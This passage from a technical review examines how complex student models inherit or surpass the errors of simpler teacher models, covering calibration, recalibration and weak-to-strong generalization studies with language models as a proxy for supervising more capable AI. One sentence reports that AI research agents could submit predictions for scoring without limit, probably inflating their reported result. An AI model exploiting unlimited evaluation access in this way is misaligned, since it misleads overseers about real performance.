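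To see what this can achieve, consider 100 uncorrelated inputs in order of decreasing variance. Only the first ten affect the truth, each contributing 0.1 to the variance of the outcome. The teacher's estimate of each weight is noisy and adds 0.004 to its squared error, for a total of 0.40. The table treats the student as having copied the first k weights fully and the rest not at all. In the last column, the teacher also lacks the first input:

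| Weights copied (k) | Student's squared error | Squared error if the teacher lacks one relevant input |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A student that stops too soon misses relevant inputs, and one that copies all 100 weights has the same error as its teacher. A student that stops between these points can be ten times as accurate as the teacher. But stopping there doesn't reduce the error from the missing input, which is about 0.1 in every row.

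Wu and colleagues derive the same pattern for *stochastic gradient descent*, the standard training method, which updates the weights after each case or small batch. The student inherits the teacher's random error in full in the directions it has learned, but only a small part of it in directions it has barely begun to learn. If the truth lies in a few strong directions, a student with enough teacher-labelled cases outperforms its teacher on average. This guarantee assumes that both models can express the truth, so it excludes structural error. The proofs also assume linear regression, a single pass through the data and new cases for the student. The researchers argue by analogy that fine-tuning a large network behaves approximately like this, but they do not prove it.

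#### How much stopping early can gain

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates the largest possible gain for networks whose first layer consists of fixed random units. Training changes only how the network combines these units. The teacher has a limited number of units and learns from unlimited true labels. The student has infinitely many units and learns only from the teacher.

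Without early stopping, the student reproduces the teacher's error. Stopping at the best time can reduce its error to roughly the square of the teacher's, but no further. If the teacher misses 10% of the variation in the truth, the student may miss only about 1%. Early in training, the student's error comes mostly from what it has not yet learned, and later mostly from quirks of the teacher's random units. The best time to stop is when neither source dominates.

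The limit again reflects structural error, which is the error that would remain after averaging many such teachers, each with different random units. Reaching the limit also requires a truth with a single level of complexity. When the truth mixes simple and complicated parts, those parts can need different stopping times, and the improvement is smaller. The calculation assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the networks behave like a simpler model with normally distributed features. Oliveira and Paquette support this assumption with simulations but do not prove it.

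All these results favour teachers whose errors are complicated and for which what they get right is simple. An anchor's errors, however, are usually smooth functions of a few important inputs. A network learns such functions early, so stopping training soon enough to avoid the errors would probably also lose what the anchor gets right. Anchors with sharp thresholds, such as short trees and point scores, are a partial exception, because a student whose training stops early may smooth out the jumps, as the lake network smoothed out its simulator's artificial swings.

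All this applies only while the student trains on the anchor's outputs, since stopping early during fine-tuning preserves the anchor's errors.

### When a student fills in what its teacher lacks

Some structural errors can shrink during training even without true labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies a linear teacher and a student with a layer of nonlinear units. Each artificial image has three patches, two with signals that indicate its class and one with irrelevant noise. The signals can be easy or hard. A hard signal can be either a pattern or its negative, and both indicate the same class. A linear model responds to the two in opposite ways, so it is right half the time on images with only hard signals. The student's design allows it to classify every image correctly.

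The student can learn the hard signals because some images contain both a hard and an easy signal, and the teacher uses the easy one to label those images correctly. Suppose that 300 images contain the hard signal for "dog", and 200 of these also contain an easy one. The teacher labels all 200 correctly, along with about 50 of the other 100, so about 250 of the 300 images carry the label "dog". A student that learns the hard signal will then predict "dog" for all 300, correcting about 50 of the teacher's mistakes. However, its predicted probability will be about 83% instead of the correct 100%, because it still reflects the teacher's errors.

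Oh and colleagues proved that, with plentiful data, the student reaches a test error near zero while it still disagrees with many of the teacher's wrong labels. In experiments, when they continued training until the student fitted every label, its test error rose again to about the teacher's level. With scarcer data, the student fits all the labels by memorising the noise patches. This does little harm on new images if there are still enough training images, but the student's performance suffers if there are too few.

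The proofs assume that images with both easy and hard signals are common enough compared with images that have only hard ones, that the easy signals are easier to learn, and that each patch has many more dimensions than there are training images. Real data may not meet these conditions. The teacher also passes on only a class, not a probability.

This result differs from Hara and Hino's because the hard signals here are correlated with easy ones, so the teacher's labels contain information about the hard signals too. Hara and Hino's missing factor was unrelated to anything in the labels, so the labels contained no information about it.

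The linear example with x₁ and x₂ shows the same effect for an anchor that outputs numbers. The anchor gives x₂ no weight, but x₂ is correlated with the anchor's predictions, so a student that starts from zero first raises its weights on both inputs. At t = 1.8 the weights are about 1.17 and 0.34, and the squared error is 0.33, about half the anchor's 0.64. With further training, the student's weight on x₂ gradually returns to zero, because x₁ alone is enough to fit the anchor's outputs, and the student's error rises back to 0.64.

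This gain is unreliable. If the correlation were −0.6, the anchor's best fit would be 0.4x₁, and the student would at first give x₂ a negative weight, although the correct weight is +1. The anchor's outputs don't show which case applies or when to stop training, so finding out requires true labels.

### A limited number of teacher-labelled cases

A student can also fail to copy its teacher because it has too few of the teacher's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) removes every other source of improvement. The teacher and student are linear models with the same inputs, both trained to completion without regularization. The teacher learns from noisy true labels and the student from the teacher's predictions on m new cases.

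When m is smaller than the number of inputs p, many sets of weights fit the teacher's predictions exactly, and the student takes the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This discards part of what the teacher knows and part of its error. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on the inputs. Suppose first that all inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. The student then keeps an average share m/p of the teacher's squared error and loses a share 1 − m/p of the true signal:

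student's squared error = (m/p) · teacher's squared error + (1 − m/p) · signal

If the teacher's squared error is 1, the signal is 4 and m is half of p, then the student's squared error is 2.5. The student's error always lies between the teacher's error and the signal, so the student cannot have a lower error than a teacher that is better than predicting zero for everyone.

The balance between inherited signal and noise changes when some inputs vary much more than others. With few cases, the student mainly learns the directions in which the inputs vary most. If these contain most of the signal, the student keeps a larger share of the signal than of the noise.

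Zeinalpour and Najafi worked out the exact range of m in which the student beats its teacher when the variances fall off as a power of their rank. The student lacks signal if it has too few cases and inherits the teacher's noise if it has too many. Depending on the noise and on how quickly the variances fall, the student may beat its teacher in one interval of m, in two separate intervals or at every m below p. When m exceeds p, a linear student recovers the teacher's weights exactly, as Saglietti and Zdeborová note.

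In a second setting, the student has more random features than the teacher. The smaller of two numbers, teacher-labelled cases or student features, then determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. When there are fewer cases than features, adding too many cases removes this benefit, but when there are fewer features than cases, more cases help. Both settings are linear in the weights that training changes, so neither covers networks that learn their own features.

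An anchor's outputs are normally not scarce, because it can easily label any number of cases. Training on fewer of them could in principle limit how exactly the student copies the anchor. But the theory describes the removal of noise spread over many inputs, and the random error in the myeloma regression involves only two. With so few inputs, a student that has seen enough cases to learn the anchor's useful pattern can probably learn its errors too.

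## When the simple model's probabilities are wrong

A simple model can rank patients correctly by risk and still give them the wrong probabilities. A complex model pretrained on those probabilities, or penalised for disagreeing with them, can inherit their errors even when the simple model's AUC is high.

Such errors are easiest to describe in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). To check an anchor, analysts fit a second logistic regression that predicts the true outcomes from the anchor's log-odds z:

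log-odds of the outcome = a + b·z

A well-calibrated anchor gives a = 0 and b = 1. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a slope b below 1 means the predictions are too extreme (overconfidence), and a slope above 1 means they are too modest (underconfidence). If b = 1 but a is not zero, the anchor has the wrong *base rate*, so its log-odds are all too high or all too low by the same amount.

A penalty amounts to training on a mixed label, so a flexible student keeps a share α/(1 + α) of the anchor's error:

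| Fault in the anchor | Effect on the odds | True risk | Anchor | Student, α = 1 | Student, α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (b = 0.5) | squared | 80% | 94% | 87% | 93% |
| Underconfidence (b = 2) | square root | 80% | 67% | 73% | 68% |
| Base rate too high | multiplied by 9 | 10% | 50% | 30% | 46% |

The last row could arise if 10% of patients die and the anchor's developer discards survivors until deaths make up half the training data. The class weighting that Kodialam and colleagues used in reverse distillation distorts the odds in the same way.

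Brown and Russell (2026), in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, measured how overconfidence passes to a student. Their teacher, a language model answering multiple-choice algebra problems, gave its chosen answer an average probability of 74.5% but was right only 44.7% of the time. A student trained partly on the teacher's probabilities averaged 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. Brown and Russell then trained a small network to read the answer from the teacher's internal states. This second teacher was well calibrated, with 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy, and its student was much closer to calibrated than the first, with 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that a student language model can also become overconfident when its teacher has privileged information.

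### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises miscalibration in one number. To compute it, sort the cases into bins by predicted probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed rate in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m/N) · |observed rate in bin m − average prediction in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of cases in bin m and N is the total. Suppose an anchor gives these results for 100 patients:

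| Average prediction | Patients | Deaths | Observed rate | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.10. The anchor is overconfident at both ends, but its average prediction over all patients (48%) is close to the overall death rate (46%), so comparing only the averages would not reveal this.

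ECE needs a large sample. With only 100 patients, a perfectly calibrated model that made these same predictions would still have an ECE of about 0.05 on average, because observed rates vary by chance. ECE also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares dozens of recalibration methods but does not rank them by ECE, partly because ECE can improve while the predictions as a whole get worse.

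### Calibrated but too coarse

An anchor that gives everyone the average risk has an ECE of zero. Suppose that two groups of equal size have true risks of 20% and 80%, and the anchor predicts 50% for both. The table includes the *log loss*, which is the average cross-entropy on the true outcomes:

| | Group with 20% risk | Group with 80% risk | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.500 |
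| Anchor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Student, α = 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.555 |

A calibrated anchor can produce an underconfident student, because the penalty pulls every prediction towards an average. The student's predictions are still better than the anchor's, but among cases where the student predicts 65%, 80% turn out positive.

*Grouping loss* is the part of the loss that comes from giving the same probability to cases with different risks. It is hard to measure because nobody knows the individual risks. *Beyond calibration* (2022) developed a lower bound for it and found that image and language networks can still have substantial grouping loss after recalibration. In one image network, ConvNeXt, the grouping loss was larger than the loss from miscalibration.

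Recalibrating the student corrects its probabilities in the example with two groups. Multiplying its log-odds by 2.24 changes 0.35 to 0.20 and 0.65 to 0.80, which lowers the log loss to 0.500. This works because the student still gives the two groups different outputs.

Now suppose there are four equal groups, defined by age and a blood marker, and the anchor uses only age:

| Group | True risk | Anchor | Student, α = 1 | Student after recalibration |
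|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, marker absent | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Young, marker present | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Old, marker absent | 30% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Old, marker present | 70% | 50% | 60% | 70% |

The anchor is again calibrated, since the average risk is 30% among the young and 50% among the old. But the student now gives 40% to two groups with different risks. Recalibration adjusts each prediction using only that prediction, so it can't give the two groups different values. At α = 8 the student gives these groups 32% and 48%, which puts them in the wrong order. Most recalibration methods can't fix this because they never change the order of predictions.

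Berta and colleagues describe this limit by splitting a model's loss into calibration error and *refinement error*, the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. No function applied to the model's outputs can reduce the refinement error. In the four-group example, reducing it requires a lower anchor weight or an anchor that includes the marker.

### Do better-calibrated teachers produce better students?

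Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, trained two small image networks on the outputs of 17 different teachers. The task was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers measured each teacher's *adaptive calibration error*, a relative of ECE that covers the probabilities of all classes and puts equal numbers of cases in each bin. Students of better-calibrated teachers were more accurate, and calibration predicted their accuracy better than the teacher's own accuracy did:

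| Student | R² with teacher's calibration error | R² with teacher's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-2 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The seventeen teachers differed in design as well as calibration, so the researchers also adjusted calibration directly by dividing each teacher's raw scores by 1.5. This makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme without changing which class it ranks first. In ordinary distillation on CIFAR-100, the change raised the student's accuracy in 10 of 11 teacher–student pairs, by 0.1 to 2.2 points, and lowered it by 0.2 points in the other. The students also became less overconfident. In one pair, the overconfident part of the ECE fell from 11.2% to 2.4% in the teacher and from 11.1% to 2.9% in the student.

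One of their results doesn't fit the explanation. For the teacher ResNet32x4, dividing the scores by 1.5 lowered the ECE from 9.3% to 2.9% but raised the adaptive calibration error, the measure behind the strong correlations, from 0.081 to 0.131. Its student still improved, from 72.7% to 73.7%. Kim and colleagues suggest that a slightly underconfident teacher balances the true labels, which act like predictions made with 100% confidence. Softer targets may therefore explain part of the benefit, whether or not they are better calibrated.

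Other studies had broadly similar results. Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, found that larger teachers produced better students once the teachers were calibrated. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, tried a *Laplace approximation*, which treats a trained network's weights as uncertain and averages the predictions of many plausible versions of the network. This made every teacher slightly less accurate, but the students improved in 11 of 12 pairs, by up to 3 points. However, teachers trained with squared error, which was meant to bring their outputs closer to the true probabilities, produced worse students than ordinary teachers did.

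#### What carries over to simple anchors

These teachers were large networks, which are often severely overconfident. A small logistic regression is less prone to this, but not immune. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that logistic regression without regularization is overconfident even when the form of the model is correct. The error is roughly proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of cases. Their proof assumes many normally distributed inputs. For an anchor with only two inputs, such as the myeloma regression, they note that classical theory applies instead, and the predictions are about equally likely to be too extreme or too modest by chance.

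Softer targets may also help less when the anchor predicts a yes-or-no outcome, because its soft labels cannot show which classes resemble each other.

The student still learns from the probabilities themselves. But expected calibration error (ECE) alone is a bad way to choose an anchor, because a constant prediction can have an ECE of zero and teach the student nothing about individual patients. The review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes earlier theoretical work in which the best teacher is the one whose outputs are closest to the true class probabilities. Log loss on held-out patients is a better measure of that closeness than ECE, because it penalises both miscalibration and predictions too coarse to distinguish patients with different risks.

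### Repairing the anchor before training

Recalibration methods learn a function that converts the anchor's outputs into better probabilities. The student then trains on the converted values. Three methods are common:

- *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a single number T. With T = 2 it turns the overconfident 94% in the first table back into 80%. It always leaves a prediction of 50% unchanged, so it can't repair a wrong base rate.
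- *Platt scaling* replaces the log-odds z with Az + B. The constant B can correct the base rate. In the first table, A = 1 and B = −ln 9 turn 50% back into 10%.
- *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher prediction should never mean a lower risk, and fits the best step function that obeys this rule. If equal-sized groups with predictions of 20%, 30% and 40% had death rates of 15%, 35% and 25%, it would merge the last two and give both 30%.

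Some software applies Platt scaling to the probabilities instead of the log-odds. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that this version cannot properly correct even a perfect model trained after discarding negative cases. The version that uses log-odds can, because discarding those cases at random only adds a constant to the log-odds.

Even Platt scaling on log-odds may be too simple. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) considered a logistic regression for two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different spreads. In that case, the correct adjustment includes a squared log-odds term in addition to the linear function that Platt scaling uses.

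The patients used for recalibration should be separate from those used to fit the anchor. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression already give the best possible fit to its training data, so Platt scaling on the same data returns A = 1 and B = 0, no matter how overconfident the regression is on new patients.

#### How many labels the repair needs

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, recalibrated boosted trees on eight tasks using between 32 and 8,192 labelled cases. Even very small calibration sets improved the probabilities. With fewer than about 2,000 cases, Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression, because isotonic regression is more flexible and overfits more easily.

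Correcting only the base rate takes fewer labels, but the number of positive outcomes limits the precision. The standard error of the constant B is roughly 1/√(nπ(1 − π)), where n is the number of cases and π the true rate. With 100 patients and a rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.33, so the corrected rate could plausibly be from 5.5% to 17.6%. With 1,000 patients, the range is about 8% to 12%.

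Recalibration often helps little when the anchor's population has not changed. *CalArena* included 832 tests of common models, including logistic regression, on yes-or-no outcomes in tabular data. Berta and colleagues found that no recalibration method consistently improved on the original predictions, and several made them worse. Recalibrating the anchor also doesn't make its predictions less coarse. The anchor that gives everyone 50% in the earlier example is already calibrated, and only recalibrating the student afterwards helps.

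### New hospitals and later years

Recalibration matters more when the simple model comes from another hospital or an earlier period. The constant in a logistic regression absorbs the average effect of everything the inputs leave out, such as the quality of treatment or how sick patients are when they arrive. If those conditions change, the constant is wrong even if every weight is still right.

*Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* gives an example from Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness that can damage the heart's arteries. Medium-to-giant aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in a cohort from Suzhou and 9.7% in one from Fuzhou, so the odds were more than four times as high in Fuzhou. The researchers updated their model by changing only its constant.

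The calibration slope can change as well. *Development and external validation of a parsimonious lactate-to-diastolic blood pressure ratio model* tested a single-input logistic regression that predicts death from septic shock. In a second cohort of 962 patients, the calibration intercept was −0.335 and the slope 0.830, so a predicted risk of 50% corresponded to an actual risk of about 42%. The evidence for a change in slope was weak, since the slope's 95% interval ran from 0.588 to 1.110, which includes 1. The researchers advise recalibrating the original model locally before using it for anything other than ranking patients.

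A model's calibration can also worsen over time. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* reports that the logistic EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, soon became outdated because patients' outcomes improved quickly. Changes in how hospitals measure an input can have the same effect. Using the model can worsen calibration too, according to *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*. If doctors treat the patients it flags, the link between the inputs and the outcome changes.

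Simple models may still stay better calibrated over time than complex ones. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope near 1 in later periods, while tree ensembles had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. But a simple form doesn't guarantee good calibration, as the review also cites a logistic regression for deaths among dialysis patients with a slope of 1.567.

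The amount of local data determines how much of an anchor to refit for a new population. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* recommends refitting the constant and slope first, and considering whether to re-estimate all the weights only when the local dataset is fairly large.

Recalibrating the anchor before training gives the student better targets. After training, a penalised or pretrained student's predictions no longer depend on the anchor, so any later change in the base rate requires recalibrating the student itself. With an additive correction, the anchor remains part of the model, so changing its constant shifts every prediction.

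## Evidence from language models with weaker teachers

Much of the experimental evidence on students that surpass a limited teacher comes from language models. People rate and correct the answers of AI models during training, and they may have to do so for models more capable than themselves. To study this problem, researchers use a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the more capable AI. They then test whether the student copies its limited teacher or surpasses it, which is the same question that an anchor raises.

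The teachers in these experiments are weaker than their students, but they are not interpretable. A typical teacher has around half a billion parameters, and nobody can list what it leaves out. The students also differ from a network that starts from random weights and trains on an anchor, because they have already trained on vast amounts of text, so they can often produce the right answer before they see any of the teacher's labels.

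### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set the pattern for later work. The researchers, at OpenAI, used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. The design has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on true labels, then let it label new cases.
2. Fine-tune a large model on those labels.
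3. Fine-tune the same large model on true labels, to find the best score it could have reached.

They summarised the outcome as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on true labels 80%, PGR is 0.5. A student that only equals its teacher has a PGR of 0. In Jia and colleagues' lake study, the network trained only on the simulator's output recovered (2.95 − 2.46)/(2.95 − 1.47), or about a third, of the gap between the simulator and a network trained on all the real measurements.

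On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but sometimes more than 40% when the teacher was close to them in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, where they usually recovered about 10%.

Burns and colleagues improved these figures, though no method worked in every setting. For language tasks, they added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the teacher. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but slightly harmed the performance of smaller students. For chess, a chain of models of increasing size, each teaching the next, worked better than having the smallest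 model teach the largest directly.

### How much the students copied

Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited teacher-labelled data, a student trained simply on those labels should end up imitating the teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. This agrees with the theory of inherited error for flexible students. The students in their experiments trained only briefly on limited data, but still copied some of the teacher's mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the teacher was often higher than the teacher's accuracy. If a teacher is right on 70% of cases and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must share the teacher's mistake on at least 10%.

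When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but identifying the peak requires true labels. Adding more teacher-labelled data can also reduce accuracy, as longer training does. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language-model distillation in which adding such data eventually eliminated the student's advantage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training, and derives bounds in which a poorly calibrated teacher limits both the student's calibration and its accuracy.

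Larger students unexpectedly repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting each other's errors when fine-tuning data are limited. In a test with artificial errors, students improved more on their teacher when its errors were hard to imitate. That is discouraging for anchors, because their errors usually follow a simple rule in a few inputs and so are probably easy to imitate.

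Flawed labels were still useful as a first stage of training. A logistic regression fitted on true labels to the large model's internal features reached 72% accuracy. It reached 78% when the large model was first fine-tuned on the weak teacher's labels, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model on true labels. The weak labels had made the right answer easier to extract, which supports using a limited teacher for pretraining and true labels afterwards.

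Burns and colleagues describe two differences between their setup and people supervising a more capable AI. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, which may make human errors easy to imitate, whereas the students in these experiments had not been trained to imitate small models. The students' pretraining data also included human-level answers to similar questions, which made the right answers easier to draw out. Both differences make the results look too good. The second matters more for an anchor's student, because a network with random initial weights has no earlier knowledge to draw out.

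### Choosing and correcting the teacher's labels

Later methods recover much more of the gap by treating the teacher's labels as evidence of varying quality. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal state whether its answer was correct. They trained this network on one labelled set of multiple-choice questions, applied it to five other sets, and kept only the answers it trusted most. The table shows average accuracy on those five sets. The teacher for the OLMo2 students scored 43.1% and the one for the Qwen3 students 52.6%:

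| Student | Before training | Randomly chosen teacher labels | Most trusted teacher labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

The first column shows how much of these students' performance comes from pretraining. Qwen3-14B had a PGR of 0.78 by Burns and colleagues' formula before it was trained on any labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure recovery from the untrained student instead of from the teacher. By that measure, training on random labels improved OLMo2-13B only 12% as much as training on true labels, while training on trusted labels improved it 96% as much. Across eight students, trusted labels did as well as true ones in five cases, significantly better in one and worse in two.

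The method still needs true labels, though they can come from a different set of questions in the same format. It works less well when the format changes, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. On a set of hard mathematics problems, 69% of the answers it kept were correct, compared with 98% for the general-knowledge questions.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used AI agents to search for better methods. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated.

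One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of case and corrects its labels with Bayes' rule. Suppose that the student, before training, gives answer A an 80% chance of being the better one, and the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such cases, the corrected probability of A is

0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

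If the teacher is right 95% of the time, the probability falls to 0.17. The correction depends on the student starting with a sensible estimate of its own. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the model gained half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the weak preferences they extracted from the untrained model. The agents' best method did work on new datasets in mathematics and programming, but another method worked in mathematics and failed in programming.

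### Smaller teachers during pretraining

All these students were fine-tuned from pretrained models. Lu and Liu instead used weaker teachers during pretraining, where the actual next word always provided a true label. Their setup is much closer to training with an anchor penalty.

They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, where lower is better. A perplexity of 9 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. They computed it on held-out text from the training source and on 11 other collections, such as legal documents and program code, and also tested accuracy on 15 sets of questions. The table shows the change for a student with 8 billion parameters, compared with training without a teacher. Positive numbers are improvements, and every model trained on 50 billion tokens. The brackets give the teacher's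 weight w in the mixed loss, which Lu and Liu chose separately for each measure:

| Teacher's parameters (billions) | Perplexity, training source | Perplexity, other sources | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −3.2% (0.2) | +1.4% (0.2) | −0.3% (0.2) |
| 1.7 | −1.9% (0.2) | +3.4% (0.2) | +0.6% (0.2) |
| 3.8 | −0.6% (0.2) | +4.8% (0.4) | +1.8% (0.2) |
| 8.0 | +0.8% (0.4) | +7.1% (0.5) | +3.1% (0.4) |

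In all six pairs where the teacher was smaller than the student, including those with smaller students, the teacher worsened perplexity on the kind of text the student had trained on and improved it on other kinds. Accuracy on questions improved in five of the six pairs.

The loss on familiar text is consistent with the formula for the best penalty weight. With 50 billion tokens from that source, the student had little noise left for a teacher to remove, so it mainly took on the teacher's errors. An untested weight between 0 and 0.2 might have done less damage.

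The gains on unfamiliar text are harder to explain. The largest in the table came from a teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of text and differing only in its random start. A teacher therefore doesn't need to be better than the student to help. Lu and Liu think that distillation transfers knowledge that generalises, but part of the benefit may come simply from training on soft labels. Testing the student on data like its training set and on data from other places can give opposite results, so anyone using an anchor needs both tests.

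### Matching a weaker model or using it as a guide

Without true labels, a strong student can lose abilities it already has. In *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) took two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one clearly better at competition mathematics than the other. The better model wrote solutions, and training pushed its probability for each token towards the weaker model's. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell towards the weaker model's, even when training used only the opening of each solution. The researchers call the experiment "reverse distillation", but unlike the method of Kodialam and colleagues, it has no second stage with true labels.

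*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to avoid this decline by using two weak models, one better than the other at some skill. It adds the difference between their predictions to the student's own starting predictions, then trains the student towards the result. Taking the difference largely cancels out what the two weak models have in common, including many of their limitations.

Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, go further and never use the weak model as a target. A *verifier*, a program that checks answers, determines what the student learns. Reinforcement learning turns its verdicts into an update g to the student's scores for possible next tokens. The researchers compare the weak teacher before and after its own reinforcement learning, and the change in its scores gives a direction d of length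 1. The student's update then becomes

g + λ(d·g)d

with λ = 0.5. This lengthens the part of g that lies along d by half and leaves the rest alone. If d = (1, 0), an update of (2, 1) becomes (3, 1). An update of (−2, 1) becomes (−3, 1), so the method also strengthens steps that go against the teacher when the verifier supports them. If g is zero, nothing changes.

Unlike a penalty, an anchor used in this way need not shift where the student settles. In the earlier example, where the true risk was 0.3 and the anchor gave 0.6, a penalty with α = 1 left the student at 0.45. If the anchor only made every label-driven step 1.5 times as long, the student would settle at 0.30 and get there sooner. The steps must be lengthened in both directions, because lengthening only those towards the anchor would make the student settle at 0.39. Park and colleagues describe a similar bias. They start by strengthening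 only the steps that follow the teacher, then gradually include the opposing ones.

They compared the methods on four kinds of task, with students about twice the size of their teachers. The scores for trained students are averages over five points during training, so they reward fast learning as well as a good final result:

| | Mathematics | Logic and number puzzles | Programming | Visual tasks with tools |
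|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| Verifier alone | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
| Matching the teacher | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| Verifier and matching | 44.0 | 44.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| Verifier, with steps along the teacher's direction lengthened | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

Students that matched the teacher improved quickly and then levelled off near its score. Lengthening the steps gave the same fast start without the plateau. On one logic puzzle, a teacher that solved only 29% of the problems helped a student reach about 88%. The researchers also tested the method that transfers a difference. On three of the tasks, it averaged 49.2, compared with 45.7 for plain matching and 60.8 for their own method.

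The dependence on a verifier is also the main limitation. When all of a student's attempts at a problem fail, the verifier rates them equally, so g is zero and the teacher cannot help. In medicine, the nearest equivalent of a verifier is the recorded outcome, which may take years to arrive.

A teacher's guidance may also be more useful where the student is failing. In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the teacher's push on the student matched the change that would most increase the student's chance of a correct answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. For a small model answering reading questions, the average was 0.044 on failed attempts and 0.011 on successful ones. Both values are low, but the match was closer on failed attempts in most of their tests, which suggests relying on the teacher mainly there. The teachers were larger models,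 or the student itself with extra information, so the finding may not hold for weaker teachers.

### When the teacher rarely saw a minority group

A student can score better than its teacher on average without improving on a minority of cases. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied this with image models, not language models. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern in the data that does not hold in general. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture, so a classifier may rely on the grass to identify them. The minority group is the exceptions, such as cows on a beach.

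Three shares matter in their theory: the minority's share a in the teacher's labelled data, its share b in the cases that the teacher labels for the student, and its share c in the test data. The formulas simplify if the student has plenty of cases and the two models represent the background in unrelated ways. The squared errors are then proportional to

- teacher: p + (c − a)² · M
- student: 1 + (b − a)² · M

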